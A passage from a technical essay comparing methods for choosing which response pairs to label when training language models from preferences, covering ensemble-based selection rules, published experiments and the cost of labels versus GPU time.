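On average, the joke and the brisk reply tie at 0. A rule that uses only the averages can't distinguish this from a tie between two wordings of the same sentence, where every head gives each wording a 50% chance of being preferred. But here the heads give the joke a 12%, 88% and 50% chance of beating the brisk reply, so a label would show which head is closest to the truth.

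Infomax selects the pair whose predicted choice probability varies most between heads, so here it picks the joke and the brisk reply. The variance for this pair is 0.145, about twice the next highest. But no head ranks either answer first, so the policy should write something else whichever of the two the annotator prefers. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection and recommends double Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, chooses each option with the probability that it is the best. Here that means drawing a head at random and taking its favourite. The double version draws again until it has two different favourites. Heads 1 and 3 favour the supportive reply and head 2 favours the four tips, so the annotator compares those two.

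The rules can also be combined by using Thompson sampling to choose one response, then pairing it with the response whose reward difference from it varies most between heads. If Thompson sampling chooses the supportive reply, the joke becomes its opponent, because the supportive reply's lead over the joke varies most (4, 0 or 2 points, depending on the head). Two pairs can have the same variance in reward difference but different variances in choice probability. The joke's lead over the brisk reply (−2, 2 or 0 points) has the same variance as the supportive reply's lead over the joke, but the variance in choice probability is more than twice as large, because extra points barely change a probability that is already near 1.

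### Selection from a frozen generator

Dwaracherla's team at Google DeepMind tested these rules without training the language model. Gemini Nano, a small model, wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and each rule picked two. A simulator built on the much larger Gemini Pro labeled these pairs in batches of 32, and the team trained the reward model on each batch before the next. To evaluate a reward model, the team sampled new responses from Gemini Nano, kept the one with the highest score, and had the simulator compare it with an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

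The generator is frozen throughout, so this experiment belongs in the top row of the four-cell grid. Double Thompson sampling needed far fewer labels than random pair selection to reach high win rates. It also beat infomax and Boltzmann exploration, which uses a single reward head and favours high-scoring responses. Active selection can save many labels when the responses are stale, but the choice of rule matters a good deal.

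An ensemble may be a better reward model than a single head even when it trains on random pairs, and that advantage would exaggerate the gain from selection. This doesn't affect the comparison between infomax and double Thompson sampling, since both use an ensemble. But the evaluation suits double Thompson sampling particularly well. The finished system returns only its top-scoring response, so the reward model mainly has to be accurate about the best candidates.

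### From offline training to guided exploration

The same group later trained the language model as well. Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using up to 200,000 prompts with one label each. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the annotator and also judged the finished policies on 1,000 separate prompts. Each algorithm changes something about the one before it:

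| Algorithm | Who writes the labelled responses | Which pair gets the label | Pairs per label in the policy update | Reward head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | SFT policy | two random samples | 1, random | linear |
| Periodic | policy refreshed every 25,600 labels | two random samples | 1, random | linear |
| Online | current policy | random two of 16 | 4, mostly extremes | linear |
| Information-directed | current policy | most uncertain two of 16 | 4, mostly extremes | small network, plus an ensemble of 100 |

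The information-directed algorithm matched 200,000 offline labels with fewer than 20,000. Asghari and colleagues plot the win rates of all four algorithms but give no figures for the two in the middle. They write that all three alternatives do much better than offline training and single out the information-directed one for its large improvement. According to a newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, the curves show that periodic and online training help but do not close the gap. Part of the tenfold gain therefore does not depend on active selection, but the size of that part is unknown without the missing figures.

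Periodic training first refreshes its generator after 25,600 labels. At 20,000 labels, where Asghari and colleagues measure the tenfold gain, it has labelled only the SFT policy's responses, just as offline training has. Periodic refreshing therefore contributes nothing at that budget, and any part of the gain that arises before selection is added must come from the online step.

That step changes much more than the age of the responses. Offline training updates the policy once per 64 labels, on one random pair per prompt. Online training updates it twice per 64 labels and uses four pairs per label. One is the labelled pair, and the other three each combine a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one. Two of those three are on prompts that get no label. Online training also trains the reward model and the policy together, whereas offline training finishes the reward model first. A team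 could adopt the larger, more selective policy update without refreshing its labels, but Asghari and colleagues report no such run.

They tried online training without a reward model, updating the policy directly on the labels. The best version did somewhat better than offline training but was not competitive with their online algorithm. This suggests that fresh labels alone don't explain the gain from the online step, and that much of it depends on applying the reward model to the unlabelled samples.

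The online algorithm also relies on what Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. For a response $y$ compared with $y'$, the policy update multiplies the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ by

$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12 + \epsilon$$

where $p$ is the reward model's predicted probability that $y$ wins and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. Each pair enters in both orders. If $p$ is 0.7 and $\epsilon$ is zero, the likely winner gets a weight of 0.2 and the likely loser −0.2. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, an invented value, the weights are 0.25 and −0.15, so the update raises the winner more than it lowers the loser.

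Without the nudge, performance rose and then collapsed. Stopping earlier or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave worse results. The nudge is a constant multiplied by a gradient that would normally average to zero over a policy's own samples. The average isn't zero here because Asghari and colleagues sample each token from only the five most probable ones and then train largely on the extremes. The nudge may work by pushing probability back toward tokens the policy already favours. Whatever the reason, the measured gain from online training depends on this term, which the offline baseline lacks.

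### The step that isolates selection

The last step of the comparison isolates the effect of selection much more cleanly. Both algorithms pick from sixteen fresh responses, so the active arm has no advantage from extra sampling, and with one comparison per prompt it can't gain by choosing more useful prompts either. The reward head changes from linear to a small network, but Asghari and colleagues found that this change did not help the other algorithms. The labelled pair also enters the policy update, so choosing it improves the policy's training data as well as the reward model's, but this is still an effect of selection.

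This makes it good evidence that selection can bring gains beyond those from fresh sampling alone. It doesn't necessarily conflict with *Random Is Hard to Beat*, because that paper tested a wide-margin rule, which doesn't measure disagreement between reward models.

The information-directed algorithm uses infomax, even though infomax lost to double Thompson sampling in 2024. This may be because the two systems use the reward model differently. The 2024 system only had to find the best response, whereas the new policy update also trains on the worst of sixteen, so the reward model now needs to be accurate on poor answers too. A trained policy probably also writes fewer answers that every head scores very low, so infomax is less likely to waste labels on them. The two experiments differ too much to test either explanation.

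One example of what the rule selects comes from a prompt that asks whether a comment on water-rich foods expresses a positive or negative sentiment. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which differ only in wording, so a label on it would be wasted. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

Asghari and colleagues picked both pairs using the reward model before it had trained on any labels, when its heads were still random. Random heads on a shared network disagree mainly about responses with different embeddings, so early on the rule mostly chooses dissimilar responses. A simpler rule, picking the two responses whose embeddings are furthest apart, might do as well at first. The ensemble should do better later, once labels have resolved its uncertainty about some differences, because a distance rule would keep choosing pairs that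 differ in those ways. But the experiment didn't test a distance rule, so we can't tell how much of the gain requires reward uncertainty.

The simulated annotator is also the judge, so the win rates can't show whether a policy exploits its errors. Asghari and colleagues developed each algorithm by trial and error, and they say they do not intend to give enough detail to reproduce the results. Other researchers would have to rebuild the intermediate steps to check the results.

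### Where the thousandfold figure comes from

The projected gain of 1,000 times at a million labels depends on two fitted curves of the form

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $w(n)$ is the win rate after $n$ labels, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each algorithm. A larger $b$ means that the remaining distance from a 100% win rate shrinks faster. If 20,000 information-directed labels match 200,000 offline ones, and a million match a billion, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed algorithm.

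The projection is very sensitive to that ratio. If it were 1.8, the projected gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold instead of thousandfold. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts, so reaching a billion labels means extending the offline curve about 5,000 times beyond its data. The formula also assumes that offline training would eventually approach a win rate of 100%. The experiment measured a more than tenfold gain in a simulator, but the thousandfold gain is a guess about the shape of two curves.

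### Thompson sampling with a learning policy

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, analyse earlier methods in terms of online interaction and active exploration, which correspond closely to fresh samples and chosen queries. They criticise methods like Dwaracherla and colleagues' for choosing from a fixed generator's responses, which may not cover the good ones, and other methods for updating the policy in only a few large rounds. Their method, SEA, updates the policy continually and chooses pairs by Thompson sampling over a reward ensemble.

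SEA consistently had higher win rates and needed fewer labels than the baselines, across models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and with DPO, IPO and SLiC. On Reddit summaries, the baselines for SEA included offline DPO and passive online DPO, which has no selection rule. All three methods used the same DPO loss, so the loss function can't explain SEA's lead. SEA also reached the same win rates with fewer labels than Muldrew and colleagues' margin rule, even when that rule ran fully online.

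However, SEA's gain over passive online DPO doesn't measure query selection alone, because the reward ensemble, not the annotator, labels some of its training pairs. In one later replication, 29% of SEA's training pairs had these synthetic labels.

Liu and colleagues also point out that the best rule depends on who sees the responses. If a chatbot asks its users to compare two answers, both should be good. If a company pays annotators, only the final policy matters. They measure the cost of showing a pair by its regret:

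$$R = r(y^*) - \tfrac12\big(r(y) + r(y')\big)$$

Here $y^*$ is the best response, and $y$ and $y'$ are the two that the annotator sees. If the true rewards in the three-head example equal the averages, showing the joke and the brisk reply gives a regret of 2, while showing the supportive reply and the four tips gives 0.17. Double Thompson sampling suits the chatbot, but for paid annotation Liu and colleagues prefer the mixed rule, which picks one response by Thompson sampling and an opponent for its uncertainty. They report that exploring purely for information, as Das and colleagues do, isn't the best choice even for paid annotation.

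### Buying labels only where the heads disagree

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, use reward uncertainty to decide whether a prompt needs a bought label at all. At each step, the current policy writes 20 responses to each of 128 prompts, and a 20-head ensemble scores them. Each head votes for its favourite response, and the vote entropy measures how divided the heads are:

$$-\sum_j \hat{p}_j \log \hat{p}_j$$

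Here $\hat{p}_j$ is the share of heads that favour response $j$. In the three-head example, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, which gives 0.64, while a unanimous vote gives 0. A threshold that adapts to each batch separates the prompts on which the heads are divided from those on which they largely agree. The annotator labels a pair chosen by the mixed rule for each prompt in the first group, and the ensemble labels the pair it is most confident about for each prompt in the second. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the ensemble trains only on the annotator's, so its own labelling errors don't enter its training data.

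Singhal and colleagues compared their method, AERO, with passive online DPO, SEA and COPO, a method that gives the policy a bonus for novel responses. A strong reward model supplied the labels. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates at the end of training, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, with the number of labels bought:

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
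| Before training | 10.1 | 8.1 | 29.7 |
| Online DPO | 12.9 (64,000) | 8.8 (64,000) | 40.5 (38,400) |
| COPO | 12.5 (64,000) | 11.1 (64,000) | 38.9 (38,400) |
| SEA | 14.2 (45,300) | 11.5 (45,300) | 44.4 (27,300) |
| AERO | 15.3 (31,500) | 11.7 (27,300) | 44.4 (18,300) |

AERO ended ahead of online DPO on all three models while using about half the labels. When Singhal and colleagues compared the methods at equal label budgets on held-out prompts, AERO also led online DPO for most of training with the small Llama model and throughout with Qwen. The same reward model supplied the labels and judged that comparison.

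In a single run on one benchmark, AERO gave the 8-billion-parameter model a win rate of 40.6% after 6,600 labels, about the same as online DPO after nearly six times as many. On Arena-Hard, with answer style controlled for, the two methods ended at 17.2% and 17.7%, compared with 17.0% for the untrained policy. The confidence intervals overlap, so Arena-Hard shows no gain from either method.

### How much of AERO's gain is selection?

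When AERO and online DPO are compared at the same number of requested labels, AERO has trained for more updates. On the small Llama model, AERO had made 500 updates by the time it had requested 27,300 labels. Online DPO requests 128 labels per update, so it would have reached that number after about 213 updates. AERO can make more updates because it also trains on prompts for which it requested no label, using synthetic labels instead. Synthetic labels made up 55% of its training pairs in these runs.

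Extra updates can't fully explain AERO's results, because it was competitive or better through much of training even when Singhal and colleagues compared the methods after equal numbers of updates. But adding synthetic labels to fresh responses amounts to judging new samples with old labels, much as Tang and colleagues' online method does. A team can get that benefit from an ordinary reward model without an acquisition function.

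The ablations used the small Llama model. In the most useful one, the researchers sent random prompts to the annotator, at the same average rate as AERO, and let the ensemble label the rest. AERO had a higher mean win rate at every label budget, and its win-rate curve was better overall in each of three paired runs. So it matters which prompts the annotator labels.

However, random routing also sends the ensemble more of the prompts on which its members disagree than AERO does, and the ensemble is more likely to label those wrongly. Some of AERO's advantage may therefore come from avoiding bad synthetic labels rather than from collecting more informative real ones. Even on the prompts that AERO gives to the ensemble, the synthetic label matched the reward model's only 76.4% of the time.

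Other parts of the method made less difference:

- AERO discards pairs on which the typical head is nearly indifferent, with a predicted chance between about 29% and 71%. This would remove two wordings of one sentence but keep the joke and the brisk reply, on which the heads hold opposite views. Turning the filter off cost a little performance late in training.

- Using one random head for each synthetic label, as in SEA, did worse than using the ensemble's average from about the middle of the label budget onward.

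- Sending the ensemble's least confident pairs to the annotator raised the number of labels to about 38,000 without improving the policy.

- A fixed share of 46% of prompts, chosen by vote entropy, worked almost as well as the adaptive threshold.

Singhal and colleagues then varied the share of prompts that the annotator labelled, with one run for each value. At 15%, the policy ended with a win rate of 66.2% after 10,400 labels. At 65%, it ended at 66.8% after 39,800. The second run used nearly four times as many labels, but the 0.6-point difference is probably within the variation between runs. AERO's own threshold gave win rates of 63.8% to 64.6% with about 27,000 labels, far more than seem necessary.

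These runs suggest that replacing bought labels with synthetic ones saves at least as much as choosing the right prompts. None of the ablations removes the synthetic labels or replaces the mixed rule with random pairs from the same 20 responses, so AERO's lead over online DPO can't be credited to selection alone.

### Responses that never turn up

Every method so far chooses among responses that some policy has already written. Suppose annotators would love an answer that talks the nervous speaker through an imagined rehearsal, but the policy writes such an answer only once in a million samples. The chance that sixteen samples include one is 0.0016%. If the same is true of all 200,000 prompts, sixteen samples per prompt should produce about three such answers in total. Choosing two of each sixteen at random would probably send none of them to the annotator, while a rule that scored them as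 uncertain might send all three. If the policy wrote such an answer once in a billion samples, the whole run would almost certainly contain none for an acquisition function to select.

The best policy may still write that answer often, because the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the exact solution can outweigh a tiny starting probability. If the answer's reward is 1.4 points higher than that of the usual answers, annotators prefer it 80% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, its odds grow by a factor of $e^{14}$, or 1.2 million, so the best policy would write it more than half the time. Fresh sampling can reach such an answer only in stages, for example through answers that merely mention a rehearsal, which the policy writes more often and annotators already prefer. Without such intermediate answers, waiting for a lucky sample may take longer than any label budget allows.

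Exploratory preference optimization (XPO), which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2024, addresses this by changing what the policy generates. It adds an optimistic term to the DPO loss, which biases the policy's implicit reward toward unfamiliar responses that might be good. The policy then generates more of them, and the labels show whether they are good. COPO's bonus works similarly and depends on an estimate of how often similar responses have already appeared.

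Optimistic methods don't fit neatly into the four-cell grid. Their responses are fresh because they come from the current policy, but the policy generates them partly because labels on them would be informative. Even if the pairs for labelling are then picked at random, the gain comes from both fresh samples and chosen queries.

The measured gains are mixed. In Singhal and colleagues' table, COPO's final win rate was 2.3 points above online DPO's on the small Llama model, with the same number of labels, but 0.4 points below it on Qwen and 1.6 below on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The lead on the small Llama is partly due to online DPO's decline from 10.2% at the previous checkpoint to 8.8% at the last. Singhal and colleagues also had to adapt COPO to their setting, and their version uses a reward ensemble to pick each pair from three responses, so these differences include some effect of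 selecting pairs. Liu and colleagues ran XPO fully online on Reddit summaries and found that SEA needed fewer labels than XPO to reach the same win rates.

These tests may not suit optimistic methods. The starting policies could already summarize a post or follow an ordinary instruction, so good answers were probably common among their samples. Optimism should help more on tasks where the SFT policy almost never succeeds, but neither comparison included such a task.

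## How to divide a budget between labels, sampling and selection

A team with a fixed budget should first sample from the current policy and pick pairs at random, because this change has the best evidence behind it. It can then look for the longest refresh interval that does no harm, and only after that test an acquisition function against random selection on the same pool. A team that tests selection first, on old responses, may spend its budget on a gain that fresh sampling would have provided anyway.

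### Fresh samples with random pairs

The first test compares responses generated by the SFT policy with responses generated by the current policy, using the same number of labels and random selection in both arms. With human labels, two collection phases are enough to start, since Xu and colleagues got roughly half of the full gain from one extra phase on the same label budget.

The result justifies continuing if the lead exceeds the variation between training runs, a judge that supplied none of the labels confirms it, and accuracy on standard benchmarks does not fall. If fresh samples don't help, the policy may still be too weak to learn from its own answers. Sun and colleagues propose a quick test of whether this is likely, which compares the policy's answers with a dataset's. If it is likely, the team should train on the dataset first and then repeat the comparison.

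### Signs of a false gain

A rising win rate isn't enough to judge a run by at any stage. In the *Random Is Hard to Beat* run that ended in empty answers, the average answer had shrunk by more than half after 100 updates, to 97 characters, although only 1 of 16 sampled answers was empty. By update 200, 10 of 16 were empty. A rule to stop when the average length fell below half its original value would have ended the run at the first check.

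Monitoring answer length won't reveal every failure. In another collapsed run, a user accepted the offer of a list of techniques, and the policy replied with a question about whether the user was frustrated with a son's school. Reading twenty answers at each checkpoint would reveal this sort of failure in a few minutes.

Benchmark accuracy can also fall without a collapse. With random selection and a weak reward model as annotator, Qwen3-1.7B won 97.9% of comparisons on harmlessness but lost 5.3 points of accuracy. The standard deviation across the three runs was only 1.5 points, so the drop wasn't due to one bad run. It seems reasonable to stop and investigate if accuracy falls by more than about 2 points.

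The last sign is disagreement between judges. Singhal and colleagues ranked four training methods twice, once by their labelling model's verdicts and once by GPT-4 Turbo's. Across nine combinations of model and training stage, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.4 to 1. These figures are rough because there were only four methods, but 0.4 is low enough that the choice of judge could decide which method a team adopts.

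### How often to refresh

If a reward model or an AI judge scores the samples, the team can hold everything else fixed and lengthen the interval from 1 update to 10, then to 100. Meta's semi-online runs suggest 10 is a sensible first try for instruction tasks and 100 for math. Each run should last as long as the final one will, because training can collapse late. If a longer interval fails, it is worth retrying at a lower learning rate.

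No experiment can prove that an interval causes no loss in win rate, so the team has to decide how large a loss it would accept. If the two policies have equal measured win rates of around 50%, ruling out a loss of 1 percentage point at two standard errors takes about 20,000 judgements of each policy. Those 40,000 judgements would cost 40 dollars with an AI judge, assuming 0.1 cents per judgement, and 40,000 dollars with people, assuming one dollar per judgement. It therefore makes sense to find the interval with an AI judge even if people will supply the training labels.

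When people label the new samples, each refresh also means waiting for their labels. Anthropic and Meta collected labels in roughly weekly rounds, and at that pace four phases take about a month. This wait can be the most expensive part if the team keeps its GPUs (the processors that run the models) reserved. The cloud provider Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists an Nvidia H200 at 5.40 dollars an hour on demand, so eight idle ones cost about 7,300 dollars a week. Releasing the GPUs between phases avoids nearly all of this cost.

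Generating responses costs much less than labeling them. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, online DPO with a 1-billion-parameter model took about 67 GPU-hours over three runs to generate 384,000 responses and train on them. At that rate, the 40,000 responses needed for 20,000 comparisons would take about 7 GPU-hours. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median posted price of 1.60 dollars an hour for a group of chips that includes the A100s used in those experiments, so the 7 hours would cost about 11 dollars. If the cost grew in proportion to model size, a 70-billion-parameter policy would cost about 800 dollars, or 4% of the cost of the labels at a dollar each.

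Retraining takes more compute if every phase restarts from the SFT policy and trains on all the labels collected so far. Two equal phases then take 1.5 times the training of a single phase, and four take 2.5 times. A team could go from one phase to two and then to four, stopping when the next doubling would improve the policy less than spending the same money on labels.

### The break-even point for selection

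*Random Is Hard to Beat* timed a full cycle of generating candidates, choosing pairs and updating the policy on them. A cycle took 180.93 seconds with active selection, which uses an acquisition function, and 8.95 seconds with random selection, a 20.2-fold difference. At Nebius's price for an H200, the extra 172 seconds cost 26 cents.

That price is not very stable. Nebius raised it from 4.50 dollars on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. H200 rents had already risen 160% since January, according to figures from the venture capital firm a16z cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Rates vary so much by provider and contract that S&P Global Energy has launched daily price assessments. Nebius also rents the same chip, starting at 0.79 dollars, to customers who accept interruptions. At that rate, the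 extra time costs 4 cents.

Whether 26 cents is a lot depends on the number of labels per cycle. *Random Is Hard to Beat* doesn't give that number, but it was probably 64, the size of one training batch. A run's roughly 10,000 labels would then take about 156 cycles, and an active run would last just under 8 hours. With one label per cycle, a run would last three weeks, which is hard to believe for an experiment with 81 active runs.

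Let $p$ be the price of a label, $k$ the number of labels per cycle, and $c_r$ and $c_a$ the computing costs of a random and an active cycle. If selection reaches the same result with a share $s$ fewer labels, it also needs fewer cycles. It pays when $(1-s)(kp + c_a) < kp + c_r$, or

$$s > \frac{c_a - c_r}{kp + c_a}$$

Here $c_r$ is 1.3 cents and $c_a$ is 27.1 cents. The table gives the smallest saving at which selection pays for itself. The label prices are assumptions. A dollar represents a human label, and 0.1 cents represents a label from a cheap AI judge. The four-GPU column applies if the timed runs used four H200s, as the paper's supervised fine-tuning did.

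| Price of a label | 64 labels per cycle, one GPU | 64 labels per cycle, four GPUs | 1 label per cycle, one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dollar | 0.4% | 1.6% | 20% |
| 10 cents | 3.9% | 14% | 69% |
| 1 cent | 28% | 60% | 92% |
| 0.1 cents | 77% | 90% | 95% |

With human labels, the computing cost of selection hardly matters, because it adds only about $40 to a $10,000 bill for 10,000 labels. With the cheap AI judge, one active cycle costs as much as 4.3 random ones, so buying more random labels is better unless selection cuts the number needed by more than three quarters. On movie reviews, Muldrew and colleagues' selection rule cut it by about a third at best, and the same rule gave no consistent gain in *Random Is Hard to Beat*.

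The cost of annotators' time matters much more than the cost of GPU time. If selected pairs take 10% longer to judge and the team pays by the hour, selection has to reduce the number of labels by about 9% to cover the extra wages. A pilot with a few hundred selected pairs and a few hundred unselected ones would show whether the selected pairs take longer.

### AERO's bill

Selection doesn't always add a 20-fold overhead. Singhal and colleagues' AERO, which sends prompts to the annotator when its reward heads disagree, generated ten times as many responses as online DPO but used only 2.4 times the GPU time. AERO runs the large shared network once per response and reuses the result for all 20 heads and the selection rules. The log-probabilities used by the entropy rule are also available during sampling, so a more efficient implementation could probably avoid part of the overhead in *Random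 Is Hard to Beat*.

These are the totals for three runs with the small Llama model, priced at Sarı's median:

| Method | GPU-hours | Labels | Cost at 1 dollar per label | Cost at 0.1 cents per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 67 | 192,000 | 192,107 dollars | 299 dollars |
| AERO | 160 | 81,800 | 82,056 dollars | 338 dollars |

AERO's extra 93 GPU-hours cost 149 dollars and replaced 110,200 labels, so it saves money when a label costs more than about 0.14 cents. With human labels, AERO would cut the bill by 57%. With the cheap AI judge, it costs 13% more but also produced a somewhat better policy. Counting GPU time alone, online DPO led for about the first 12 GPU-hours of a run and AERO led after that, so a team with an almost free judge might still prefer AERO for a long run.

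We can't credit this saving to selection alone. AERO also needs a warm-up, which used 1,024 labels before any prompts were routed by disagreement. That would be about half the budget of a team that can afford only 2,000 labels. Since AERO's adaptive threshold seems to request more labels than necessary, a team could start by sending a fixed 15% of prompts to the annotator and raise the share only if the win rate suffers.

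### Testing an acquisition function

With human labels, selection pays for itself if it saves 0.4% of the labels, but a saving that small is far too small to measure. If a tenfold increase in labels adds 5 points of win rate, as in the earlier example, a saving of 0.4% is worth less than a hundredth of a point. Even a saving of a third is worth only 0.9 points. Distinguishing 0.9 points from zero takes about 26,000 judgements of each policy, which would cost 52 dollars with the cheap AI judge and 52,000 dollars with people.

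The team should first test the selection rule with an AI annotator, using the refresh interval and roughly the label budget planned for the real run. The active and random arms each need at least three training runs. A rule that measures reward uncertainty is a better first candidate than one that favors wide margins. The team should use the rule in the real run only if the active arm needs fewer labels in most test runs, the saving exceeds the break-even share, and an independent judge confirms the result. If the two arms perform equally well, random selection is the better choice because it is simpler and can't go wrong in unexpected ways.

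A good result with an AI annotator may not carry over to people. AERO's annotator was a reward model that always gives the same answer to the same question, whereas people are inconsistent, especially on close pairs. Letting the rule choose half of each human batch and picking the other half at random is one hedge. The random half also provides an unbiased measure of the reward model's accuracy, because pairs chosen for being uncertain make any reward model look less accurate than it is.

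### Spending on people and spending on AI judges

Suppose a team has 20,000 dollars for human judgements at a dollar each, with GPU time paid separately. It could spend the money like this:

- 4,000 labels on the SFT policy's responses, to train a first reward model and policy.

- 6,000 labels on a new set of prompts, half on the SFT policy's responses and half on the updated policy's responses to the same prompts.

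- 2,000 judgements between the two policies that result. The standard error is 1.1 points, so a split wider than about 52 to 48 would be hard to put down to chance in the judging.

- 8,000 labels on responses from whichever generator won, in one or two phases.

Testing uses only a tenth of the budget, and the other 18,000 judgements all become training data. If the acquisition function passes its trial with an AI annotator, using it on the whole last batch would add about $32 of GPU time at the rate measured in *Random Is Hard to Beat*.

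With the cheap AI judge, 20,000 dollars would buy 20 million labels, far more than any experiment described here used. GPU time becomes the limit, so there is little reason to economise on labels. The judge can label fresh samples at every update, so there is no need to collect them in phases. Spare money is probably better spent on a stronger judge, since Guo and colleagues' online DPO beat offline DPO on summaries only with their largest annotator. Some of it should still pay for people to check the finished policy. But if the judge costs 10 cents a call, selection covers its cost once it saves about 4% of the labels, and the team is in much the same position as one that pays people for labels.

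A team could also combine the two by running AERO with human annotators. They would first have to change the procedure, because it needs new labels at each of 500 updates. If people took a day to return each batch, the run would last more than 16 months. Larger batches would shorten the run, but the ensemble would then choose prompts using older labels, and Singhal and colleagues didn't test how much of the saving would remain.
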